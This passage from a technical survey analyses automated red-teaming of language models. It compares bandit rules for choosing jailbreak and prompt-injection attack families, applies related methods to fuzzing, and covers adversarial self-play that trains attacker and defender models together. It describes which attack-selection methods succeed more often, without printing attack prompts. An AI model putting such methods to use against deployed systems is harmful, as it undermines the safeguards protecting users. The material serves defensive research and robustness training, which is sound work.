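| Round-robin | 78.0% ± 5.7 | 29.0% ± 6.3 | 80.0% ± 5.5 |
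| Epsilon-greedy | 85.0% ± 4.9 | 57.0% ± 6.9 | 85.0% ± 4.9 |
| UCB | 84.0% ± 5.1 | 65.5% ± 6.6 | 87.5% ± 4.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 84.0% ± 5.1 | 70.5% ± 6.3 | 87.0% ± 4.7 |

The margins are 95% intervals calculated here from the counts. They cover only chance variation in the results of individual attacks. The true uncertainty is larger, because a rule could settle on a different family in a repeat run.

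Learning made a big difference only on Claude, where all three learning rules beat round-robin by at least 28 points. On Nova Pro they led by 5 to 7.5 points, about the smallest difference that 200 attacks can detect. The 78% reported for round-robin on Llama appears to be wrong, because the paper's breakdown by attack family adds up to 164 successes, or 82%. If the breakdown is right, the learning rules gained only two or three points. Dropping the one weak family, which succeeded 16 times in 29, would have raised round-robin to 87%, more than any learning rule achieved, although that choice relies on hindsight.

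These counts are too small to rank the learning rules. Thompson sampling beat UCB by five points on Claude, with an interval from −4 to 14. The only clear difference is its lead over epsilon-greedy on the same model, which was 13.5 points with an interval from 4 to 23. On the other two models, all three rules were within 2.5 points of each other. A tester would need about 1,400 scored attacks per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, and about 20,000 for a difference of one point, like the one on Llama.

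The rules' ranking on Claude mostly reflects how much each was set to explore. One attack family succeeded about 72% of the time, and the next best about half the time. Thompson sampling used the best family for 198 of its 200 attacks. UCB used it for only 136, and would have had about 15 more successes if it had used it for the other 64 as well, which is enough to explain why it finished behind Thompson sampling. Even if epsilon-greedy had known the best family from the start, its random choices would have limited it to about 59%, close to the 57% it scored. If it had made 10% of its choices at random instead of 30%, that limit would have been about 68%. UCB's exploration constant was also larger than usual, at 2 instead of √2. With other settings, the rules might have finished in a different order.

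The developers chose UCB for their competition entry, partly because it kept using more of the families. On Nova Pro, UCB used all seven and had 175 successes, while Thompson sampling used three and had 174, so the wider coverage didn't reduce successes. On Claude, UCB used four families and Thompson sampling used two. The test counted successes rather than distinct flaws, so it can't show whether the wider coverage found more distinct flaws.

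A second layer of the system chose among ten categories of harmful goal. On Llama, epsilon-greedy scored highest at this layer (87.5%), followed by Thompson sampling (86.5%), UCB (85%) and round-robin (84%). The developers picked epsilon-greedy for it, although chance could easily explain the 3.5-point spread.

In the competition's second tournament, UCB directed 200 attacks at each of five defending models, with success rates from 15.5% to 66%. Against one defender, it made 111 attacks from a family that succeeded 25% of the time and only 69 from a family that succeeded 43%, possibly because it learned from the team's own judges, whereas the official scores came from a code-analysis tool and human raters. No other rule ran in that tournament, so its results can't be used to compare UCB with other rules.

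### Ten attack styles and a few attempts each

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Bandit*, trained ten attack generators, each specialised in one style, and used epsilon-greedy or UCB to choose among them. Epsilon-greedy chose at random 10% of the time, and UCB used the standard constant. A safety classifier scored each response to guide the learning. For the final results on the AdvBench benchmark, the researchers instead counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, even if it was harmless.

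The test set had about 104 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target | Epsilon-greedy, 1 attempt | UCB, 1 attempt | Epsilon-greedy, 10 attempts | UCB, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 71.2 | 63.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4 | 33.7 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6 | 30.8 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
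| GPT-4o mini | 31.2 | 24.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 29.8 | 85.6 | 93.3 |

With one attempt per request, epsilon-greedy led on five of the six models. With ten attempts, UCB led on three and epsilon-greedy on one. Ziakas and colleagues attribute this to UCB's wider exploration, which lowers its success rate at first but raises it over several attempts. That is plausible, but none of the twelve differences exceeds its 95% margin of error if the two runs are treated as independent. UCB's lead of 7.7 points on GPT-4o, for example, has a margin of 8.3. A request-by-request comparison would be more precise, since both rules were tested on the same requests, but the paper reports only totals.

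The pattern did not hold on a second benchmark, HarmBench, where a trained classifier judged success. With ten attempts, epsilon-greedy led on five of six models. Its largest lead was on Llama 2 13B, 67.5% against 51.0%. If the test used all 200 of HarmBench's standard requests, the margin of error on that difference is about 9.5 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. With 20 attempts, the lead shrank to six points.

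A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B compared epsilon-greedy with choosing styles uniformly at random. With untrained generators, the bandit raised the one-attempt success rate from 38.5% to 50.9%. With trained generators, it raised the rate from 55.8% to 58.7%, a gain of about three requests in 104. Training the generators helped more than choosing among them with the bandit, perhaps because training left fewer weak styles to avoid.

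Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit's choices to diagnose which styles a model is most vulnerable to. Epsilon-greedy and UCB gave conflicting diagnoses for three of the four models examined. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used one style for 71% of its attacks, while UCB used a different style most often, for 35% of its attacks. Either several styles worked about equally well or epsilon-greedy kept repeating one that happened to succeed early. In both cases, a style's share of the attacks is a poor measure of the model's weakness. Each style's success rate, along with its number of trials, would be more informative.

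### Hundreds of millions of combinations

The lists in the first two studies were short enough to try every option many times. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. Pairing one request with one tactic gives more than 670 million options, too many for an algorithm to keep a separate estimate for each.

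The method is a form of Thompson sampling in which a small neural network predicts success from the meaning of the two texts. Each trial has four steps.

1. Draw 500 pairs at random from the full set.
2. For each pair, compute a predicted success rate and an uncertainty, and draw a score from the normal distribution they define.
3. Send the highest-scoring pair to a language model, which writes the attack.
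4. Train the network on the judge's verdict. If the attack succeeded, bar that exact pair from later trials.

The network scores pairs by meaning, so one success raises the scores of similar untried pairs. Zymet and colleagues compared two versions with an existing method that combines texts at random. The "subtle" version draws its scores from wider distributions than the "aggressive" version, so it explores more. Each had 10,000 trials against each of three models. The table gives the number of successful attacks, followed by the number of different harmful requests among them.

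| Target | Random combination | Subtle version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,521 / 2,408 | 3,626 / 3,021 | 5,673 / 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | 876 / 864 | 1,552 / 1,321 | 4,500 / 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,830 / 1,763 | 2,465 / 2,240 | 5,579 / 1,900 |

With 10,000 trials, the 95% margin on each success rate is at most one percentage point, so chance in individual attacks cannot explain these differences. On all three models, the aggressive version had the most successes, but the subtle version succeeded on the most distinct requests. Against Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random combination but succeeded on only 22% more distinct requests. The subtle version had 77% more successes than random combination and succeeded on 53% more distinct requests.

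Two different requests may expose the same flaw, so this count only roughly measures the number of distinct failures. Zymet and colleagues also measured how similar the successful attacks were in meaning. The subtle version's attacks were about as varied as those from random combination, while the aggressive version's grew more alike during the run. Both versions still covered a similar range of harms on Llama 3 70B, though the aggressive one concentrated on medical and health topics.

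The comparison with random combination shows the value of learning from past results. It provides little evidence about random versus deterministic exploration, because random combination learns nothing. A smaller experiment on Mistral 7B compared the two more directly by replacing Thompson sampling with UCB. The success rate at the end of the run was about 75% with UCB and 75% to 78% with Thompson sampling under two similar settings. The UCB version still explored partly by chance, since it could choose only among the 500 pairs drawn at random for that trial.

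How much the algorithm explored therefore mattered more than whether it used random scores or confidence bounds. The contents of the list mattered too. With three tactics per request instead of one, an aggressive version had slightly fewer successes against Mistral 7B, 5,414 instead of 5,673, but the number of different requests rose from 2,613 to 3,663. (It also used a setting that favoured exploitation more strongly.)

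The network's training on one model partly transferred to another. After training against Mistral 7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of 5,000 attacks on Llama 3 70B without further learning. Random combination succeeded in 8.8%, and a network trained on Llama 3 70B in 45.0%. A red team testing a new model could start from an old selector and skip some early trials, though it would also inherit the old selector's blind spots.

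### Counting bugs in software and processors

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many altered inputs and watching for faults. A fuzzer keeps a pool of promising inputs, called seeds, and repeatedly selects which one to alter next. This selection is similar to choosing an attack family in red-teaming, except that fuzzers can usually check for faults mechanically and researchers can count distinct bugs. Seeds that lead to bugs can rarely be identified in advance, so most bandit methods reward the fuzzer for reaching code that no earlier input has run.

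*MABFuzz* (Gohil, Kande and colleagues, 2023) compared epsilon-greedy, UCB and Exp3 on open-source processor designs, with ten seeds as the arms. The reward was the number of newly covered points in the design. Seeds eventually run out of new points, so the researchers replaced any seed that had found none in its last three turns. They repeated each experiment at least three times and reported how much faster each rule found seven known bugs than an existing fuzzer did. The table converts these speedups into numbers of tests.

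| Bug | Existing fuzzer | Epsilon-greedy | UCB | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 600 | 385 | 46 | 133 |
| V2 | 1,480 | 2,027 | 655 | 178 |
| V3 | 239 | 4 | 31 | 20 |
| V4 | 1,200 | 494 | 811 | 984 |
| V5 | 2.5 | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| V6 | 141 | 61 | 67 | 60 |
| V7 | 927 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

(The paper's text gives 25 tests for the existing fuzzer on V5, ten times the figure in its table.)

Exp3 found four of the bugs sooner than UCB, and UCB found three sooner than Exp3. Epsilon-greedy was the fastest of the three on V3, V4 and V7. Gohil and colleagues therefore conclude that no rule is best for every bug. Exp3's arithmetic mean speed-up over the existing fuzzer was 14.6, compared with about 30 for UCB and 54 for epsilon-greedy, but most of each figure comes from V7. Exp3 ranks first instead of last by geometric mean, which limits the effect of a single huge ratio, with 4.8 compared with 4.6 for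 epsilon-greedy and 4.0 for UCB.

Some of these results have little to do with learning. There are ten seeds, so a rule that finds a bug in three or five tests has not tried them all, and its result depends mostly on the order in which it tried them. The difference between epsilon-greedy and UCB on V7 is an example.

The settings also probably made Exp3 choose seeds almost uniformly at random and UCB choose them almost greedily. The researchers divided Exp3's rewards by the total number of coverage points but left UCB's rewards as raw counts. Suppose a design has 10,000 points and a test covers ten new ones. If the seed had a 10% chance of being chosen, Exp3 raises its weight by only 0.01%, so its choices stay close to uniform. UCB records a reward of 10, while its exploration bonus for a seed with ten trials after 1,000 tests is about 1.2. UCB therefore follows the seeds' past average rewards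 closely as long as tests still cover many new points. The comparison may reflect the difference between nearly uniform and nearly greedy choice more than the difference between the two algorithms as their theory describes them.

*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2023) introduces T-Scheduler, which uses Thompson sampling to test ordinary software. For each part of the program's code, it keeps a distribution for the chance that an input reaching that part will uncover new behaviour. It draws a value from each distribution and picks a seed that reaches the part with the highest draw. On its own, this rule tends to keep picking the same few seeds, so the researchers added a correction that favours rarely reached code.

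They tested three versions on the Magma benchmark, a set of programs with known bugs, in ten 72-hour trials. The totals below add up the bugs found in each trial.

| Scheduler | Bugs found in ten trials |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, no correction | 468 |
| Thompson sampling, correction fixed at its average | 468 |
| Thompson sampling, correction drawn at random | 477 |
| FAST, the best hand-designed rule in the AFL++ fuzzer | 472 |

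Over ten trials, the version that draws the correction at random found nine more bugs in total than the version with a fixed correction. It also found more distinct bugs and was more often the first to find one, but the totals are too close to show a real advantage for extra randomness. Luo and colleagues describe the fixed-correction version as deterministic, yet by their formula it still draws a random value for each part of the code. If the formula is right, both versions used randomness, and the experiment tested only the effect of adding one more source of it.

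The hand-designed rule did nearly as well as the best bandit and outscored the other two versions. Learning can slow a fuzzer's decisions, which leaves time for fewer tests. Luo and colleagues found that an earlier fuzzer based on reinforcement learning more than doubled the overhead without finding more. Decision time matters less in red-teaming, where running the attack takes most of the time. Zymet and colleagues' 10,000-trial runs took 10 to 12 hours, about four seconds per attack, and were about as fast with the bandit as without it.

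*EcoFuzz* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) models the choice of seeds as a variant of the adversarial bandit problem and reports finding 12 vulnerabilities in GNU Binutils and other software. The word "adversarial" can mislead here, because a program under test has no aims, and its rewards change because the fuzzer uses up the undiscovered code. A seed that stops leading to new code gives a bandit algorithm much the same rewards as an attack that a defender has started to block. But the exhausted seed will not recover when the fuzzer switches to other seeds, whereas a defender may stop blocking the attack when the attacker tries others.

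### Targets that did not fight back

| Study | Rules compared | Exp3 against UCB | Did the target adapt during the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RedTWIZ*, controlled test | Round-robin, epsilon-greedy, UCB, Thompson sampling | No | No |
| Ziakas and colleagues | Epsilon-greedy, UCB, uniform choice | No | No |
| Zymet and colleagues | Thompson sampling, random combination, UCB in one experiment | No | No |
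| Gohil and colleagues | Epsilon-greedy, UCB, Exp3 | Yes | No, but seeds ran out |
| Luo and colleagues | Three versions of Thompson sampling, hand-designed rules | No | No, but undiscovered code ran out |

None of these tests covered the full game, in which the defender also learns which setting to use. Only one compared Exp3 and UCB directly, and it did so on processors. On the defence side, Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, used Exp3-IX to choose one of 100 texts meant to halt a misused AI agent. The chosen text stopped agents in 47.1% of the trials that reached it, compared with 46.3% for a handwritten text.

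The competition that *RedTWIZ* entered came closest to an adaptive defence, because the defending teams could improve their models between tournaments. The system's overall success rate fell from 34.9% in the second tournament to 12.3% in the third, even though its developers had refined the attacks and added the second layer of planning. They attribute the drop to more resilient defenders. Because the defenders adapted between tournaments, the result does not show how a selection rule would perform against a defender that changes its settings between attacks.

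The three red-teaming studies also compared their selection rules on language models from 2024 or earlier. Many of the attacks succeeded more than half the time, so a few dozen trials could identify a good family of attacks. Against a model that fails once in 100 attempts, the same 200 attacks would produce about two successes, too few for any of these rules to learn much.

A fixed target favours rules that settle quickly on one option, because it doesn't adapt when they become predictable. If a defender does adapt, the longer such a rule has succeeded with one attack, the more attempts it wastes after that attack is blocked. For example, suppose that in Thompson sampling's run against Claude, a defender had started blocking the attack family the rule used most after 100 scored attacks. Counting the probing stage, that family would by then have had about 128 trials and 92 successes, so it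 would have taken roughly another 56 failures to bring its average down to the 50% of the next best family. If the defender had started blocking after 20 attacks, about 21 failures would have been enough.

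## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

In the tests described so far, the attacker chose from a list people had written in advance, and the target did not adapt from one attack to the next. In some newer systems, both sides are language models and both learn. The attacker writes its own attacks, reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely, and the defender trains on the attacks that got through. These systems come closest to the two-player red-teaming game, but they have no finite payoff matrix, so most bandit guarantees do not apply directly.

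### What replaces the matrix

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so its mixed strategy is a distribution over whole texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ attacks of 300 tokens, too many for a table with a row for each. A function of two neural networks therefore replaces the table entry *A*(*i*, *j*). It gives the average harm score when one network writes a prompt and the other answers it. The defender moves second, so its strategy has to cover every prompt it might receive.

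Several of these systems use the learning rule GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same harmful goal, and a judge scores each one. An attack's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge records only success or failure and four of 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

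Like Exp3, this rule draws attacks at random and learns only from those it drew. Exp3 keeps a separate weight for each attack, whereas a network's parameters affect all its outputs, so rewarding one attack makes similar attacks more likely too. This lets the network learn from a tiny sample of the possible attacks, but it also means the network can drift quickly towards a single kind of attack.

### One training cycle

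OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues trained mainly on prompt injection (planting malicious instructions in material that another model reads), follows this cycle:

1. The system draws a task and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It selects the part of the defender's input that the attacker may change, and gives the attacker a harmful goal.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and then submits one attack. The trial runs do not count.
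4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns zero.
5. The defender continues its task with the submitted attack in place.
6. The system scores the attacker on reaching the harmful goal, and the defender on resisting and finishing its task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 3 gives the attacker much more information than bandit feedback does, because the attacker can study the defender's responses before committing to an attack. In a test with an untrained attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising an attack based on those responses worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. The difference was larger when the attacker had more queries.

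Other systems update the two sides in turn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft system that trains one side for ten steps while the other stays frozen, then swaps them. The attacker also gets a head start, because fending off weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. If both sides start untrained, the defender soon wins almost every time and has little to learn from.

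### An equilibrium at which every answer is safe

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed prompt, the defender answers it, and a judge model labels the result. In the idealised game, the defender maximises the average of a reward *r* and the attacker minimises it. An unsafe answer earns −1, a refusal earns 0, and a safe and useful answer can earn up to 1.

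The theorem states that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. To prove it by contradiction, suppose the equilibrium defender would answer some prompt unsafely. An attacker who always sent that prompt would hold the defender's average reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average at equilibrium must be −1. But the defender could raise its average to 0 by refusing every prompt, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

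The proof assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, for which nothing beats a refusal, and the defender would answer prompt B unsafely half the time and excellently half the time. Prompt B then averages 0, the same as prompt A, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The defender gains nothing by improving its answer to B, because B never arrives. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though the defender's answer to B can be unsafe. More generally, if the best safe answer to a prompt earns *m*, the chance of an unsafe answer at equilibrium is at most *m*/(1 + *m*). This limit is one half when *m* is 1 and zero when refusing is the best choice, which is probably the case for most plainly harmful prompts.

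The assumption about refusals guarantees that the defender always has a safe move, but it also allows a model that refuses everything to be at equilibrium, provided there is at least one prompt for which no response does better than a refusal. Self-RedTeam's actual rewards therefore penalise refusing harmless prompts. The theorem also takes the judge's standard of safety as given, and its proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

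The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the four that had already had ordinary safety training, measures of safe behaviour improved by an average of 33% to 45%. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark fell from 74% to 37%. Training the same model on fixed attacks reduced the rate only to 51%, though on another benchmark, DAN, both methods reached about 10%. The trained models were still far from the theorem's endpoint. An automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded against the three Qwen models 62% to 80% of the time, compared with 76% to 88% before training.

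### The case against a zero-sum game

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that strictly opposed rewards make the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker wins by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then learns to resist confusion instead of manipulation. Their system, AdvGame, rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, and gives neither side a reward for gibberish.

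This objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam than it seems. If the defender answers a harmless prompt with gibberish, it wins under Self-RedTeam's rules because the reply is neither harmful nor a refusal. If it answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, it gains the points for avoiding harm but loses those for refusing. The problem arises mainly if one reverses AdvGame's rewards, which depend on the quality of the answer.

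AdvGame also uses separate networks for the attacker and defender, on the grounds that a model able to write attacks is itself unsafe. It replaces numerical scores with a judge that picks the better of two outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared AdvGame's defenders with their own, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

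| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 81.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 93.6 |

AdvGame's defender resisted the most attacks, but it also refused the most harmless prompts. The table doesn't show how much of this comes from dropping the zero-sum objective, because the systems also differ in their judges, learning rules and networks. AdvGRPO kept directly opposed rewards on harmful prompts and did well on both measures. The figures for Self-RedTeam come from Paulus and colleagues and are much less favourable than those of its developers, who reported 22% on DAN and 96% of harmless prompts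 answered, from the same starting model.

Outside the zero-sum setting, the game no longer has a single value, and low regret on both sides no longer implies that the average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Paulus and colleagues still obtain a unique equilibrium by penalising each model for moving away from its starting point. The defender receives the prompt before answering, so its best reply to each prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. With those replies fixed, the attacker also has a single best strategy.

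### Training against several defenders

When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on one narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders that resisted different kinds of attack made it search for each one's particular weakness. In one run with nine defenders, the attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight. These defenders were frozen, so their variety must have been enough to produce this effect.

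A separate experiment trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an untrained one, an untrained one that could test its drafts, and one that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that did not learn. These attackers did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one strategy.

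GPT-Red's final training run used past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had written. When GPT-Red attacked the new model in scenarios held out from training, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. On other held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best category. It also resisted every attack in a human-written collection, after the researchers corrected one grading error.

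Most of these tests use the same attacker that supplied the training data, although the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. The human attacks are more independent, but they were written against earlier models. Training a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself would be a harder test.

### How the attacker's range narrows

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that their attacker drifted towards a small set of approaches as it trained. In November 2026, Chris Tava of Microsoft published two studies of this problem. Both pair a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini. For each of its updates, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals. After every second attacker update, the defender trains on up to 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless prompts.

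Tava measures diversity by converting attacks on the same goal into vectors that represent their meaning and averaging the distances between them. Dividing this average by the untrained attacker's gives "attack diversity retention", which is 1 if the spread has not changed and 0.5 if it has halved.

The first study, from Tava's (2026) *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, covers three runs of 24 attacker updates. Diversity retention ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while the share of goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, diversity rose above its starting level during the first few updates, to 1.41 and 1.66, before falling. One attack family grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

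In the second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) investigates what causes the narrowing by comparing three new runs: one with a learning defender, one with a frozen defender, and one in which the attacker learns at half the usual rate. Tava also reanalyses the records of the first study's three runs, so the two papers cover six runs in total.

| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
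|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Diversity retention after 24 updates | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Update at which it first fell below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Share of test attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The learning defender seemed to have preserved most of the attacker's diversity after 12 updates, but it made almost no difference after 24. Halving the learning rate slowed the loss of diversity further, but it also slowed the attacker's progress. At matching success rates, the run with the halved rate was less diverse than the one with a learning defender and the usual rate. When 40% to 60% of test attacks succeeded, its diversity retention averaged 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.87 to 0.93, although these averages come from only a few measurements.

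The likely cause is the reward, which counted only success. In all 72 updates of the older runs, successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole, so rewarding them pushed the attacker towards a narrower range of attacks. Late in the new run with a learning defender, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Dropping the weaker group helps an attacker minimise regret, but it removes a productive source of attacks for a red team looking for different failures.

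The learning defender was about as easy to attack as the frozen one. Near the end of training, 57% to 65% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 51% to 67% against the frozen defender. Each defender update took only about 12 optimisation steps. A defender that blocked the attacker's most common attack might force the attacker to keep its attacks more varied, and Tava notes that the results may not extend to stronger or more frequent defender training.

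The results have other limits. Each of the three new conditions had one run, and the runs with learning and frozen defenders already differed by 0.16 after two updates, before the first defender update. Tava extended the runs from 12 to 24 updates after seeing the earlier results. One judge decided what counted as a success, and one model measured diversity. Attacks also grew longer during training, which caused part of the decline in measured diversity. In the first study, Tava chose when to stop after looking at the data, so the reported margins of error may be too narrow.

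Self-RedTeam's results look more encouraging. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. But Tava's comparison would have looked similar if it had ended after 12 updates, and Self-RedTeam's training stopped after 200 steps. The systems differ too much to compare these numbers directly, so it is unclear whether Self-RedTeam's attacker would have come to rely on fewer tactics later.

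Making an attacker's word choices more random does not solve the problem of it repeating one strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep a model's token choices varied. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept token choices random, but the attacker still used the same dominant strategy. A model can vary its wording without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies unlike those it has already used.

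### Replaying old failures

A model trained only on its latest opponent can forget how to handle earlier ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to a self-play system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The system stores the prompts from successful attacks for the defender to practise on, and the goals of failed attacks for the attacker. It discards an item once the player practising on it earns a reward of at least 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

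A version of UCB decides which stored items to replay. Item *i* gets the priority

(1 − *r*ᵢ) + √2 × √(ln *N*/(*n*ᵢ + 1)),

where *r*ᵢ is the latest reward on the item, *n*ᵢ is the number of times the system has replayed it, and *N* is the number of items in store. The first term favours hard cases and the second favours neglected ones. Each replay overwrites the old reward instead of averaging it with the new one. This suits a model that keeps changing, because an average would include scores from versions that no longer exist.

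Each store holds roughly 80 items for most of the run. At that size, the second term is 2.96 for an item the system has never replayed and 2.09 for one it has replayed once. The first term can differ by at most 0.5 between items, because the system discards any item with a reward of 0.5 or more. The system therefore replays every new item once before repeating any, and difficulty affects the order only after that.

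Wang and colleagues tested four models against six attack methods. The table gives averages over the 24 combinations, calculated here from the published results.

| Version | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Separate attacker and defender models | 7.8% |
| No replay | 6.4% |
| Replay, items chosen uniformly at random | 5.5% |
| Full system, items chosen by UCB | 4.0% |

Replay helped even when items were chosen at random, and it helped more when UCB chose them, although uniform choice did slightly better in four of the 24 combinations. This is a rare direct comparison of a deterministic rule with a random one inside self-play, but it does not isolate the effect of exploration, because the UCB rule also prefers hard cases. A random rule weighted towards hard cases would be a fairer comparison. In the first row, the shared model was more robust, which conflicts with Paulus and colleagues'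 argument for separate models.

Without a memory, the two players' rewards swung back and forth around 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute this to each side overfitting to its current opponent and forgetting earlier ones. With a memory, both players' rewards tended to rise. The two rewards for any exchange add up to 1, so the players cannot both improve on the same exchanges. The reward curves presumably also include replayed items, which differ for the two roles.

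### Which bandit results survive

Exp3's regret bound holds even when payoffs change, so an Exp3 attacker choosing from a finite list would keep its guarantee while the defender's network trained. The guarantee would be less useful, though, because it compares the attacker only with the best single attack over the whole run. If one attack worked only in the first half and another only in the second, each would average half its peak score, and an attacker with low regret might do no better than that.

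The result that average strategies approach equilibrium no longer holds when attackers and defenders are trained against each other, because it relies on adding up scores from a single fixed matrix. Suppose a defender learns to block the attacker's main family of attacks halfway through a run, and a second family begins to work. The average strategy still draws about half its attacks from the blocked family, while the latest strategy may have dropped it altogether. UCB has a similar weakness, since its confidence bounds assume that old scores still describe the current model.

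It takes an experiment to decide whether to keep the latest model or a mixture of earlier ones. In the severe-and-mild game, play circled between strategies because the defender had to commit before seeing the attack. A defender that reads the prompt first could in principle learn the right answer to each prompt separately, so nothing would make it circle. Real networks cannot keep the answers fully separate, because learning to refuse one prompt also changes the answers to others.

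The evidence for circling is mixed. Wallace and colleagues tested successive versions of their attacker against successive versions of the defender and found that later attackers were almost always better against all of them, so at least the attacker was improving on that task rather than circling. The swings that Wang and colleagues saw without a memory look more like circling. AdvGame generates its training data with a moving average of each network's parameters. This smooths out sudden changes, but a network with averaged parameters does not behave like a random draw from the earlier networks, so the averaging theorem does not apply.

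Storing frozen copies of the models restores a finite game. Each stored attacker is a row of a matrix and each stored defender is a column. The copies no longer learn, so existing entries stay fixed as training adds new rows and columns. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders, running 100 attacks for each pair takes 40,000 attacks. Adding another attacker takes 2,000 more.

### Double oracle

The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, builds such a matrix deliberately. Its "oracles" are procedures that find the best reply to a given opponent. For language models, each oracle would be a training run.

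1. Start with a few attackers and defenders, and estimate the payoff matrix between them.
2. Solve this small game for its equilibrium.
3. Find the best attacker against the equilibrium mix of defenders, and the best defender against the equilibrium mix of attackers.
4. If neither does better than the current equilibrium, stop. Otherwise, add whichever do better to the lists and go back to step 2.

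In the severe-and-mild game, suppose the lists start with only the severe family and setting M. The defender's best reply is setting S, which blocks the severe family. Adding S to the defender's list makes the equilibrium the severe family against S, with value zero. The attacker's best reply to S is the mild family, and adding it makes the small game identical to the full game, with value 2/9.

When the method stops, the equilibrium of the small game is also an equilibrium of the full game, because neither side could do better with a strategy outside the lists. Depending on the game, the method may need to add only a handful of strategies before it stops, or almost all of them. In BIGGERNUMBER, where the larger binary number wins, it could add 1 in reply to 0, then 2 in reply to 1, and so on, which would take about a million rounds with 20-digit binary numbers. If the oracle happened to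 reply with the largest number, the method would stop almost at once.

Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2024 that the number of rounds the method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description. In one class of multi-move games, this growth depends on unlucky choices among equally good replies, but in another, where players see only part of the state of play, it occurs however the method breaks ties.

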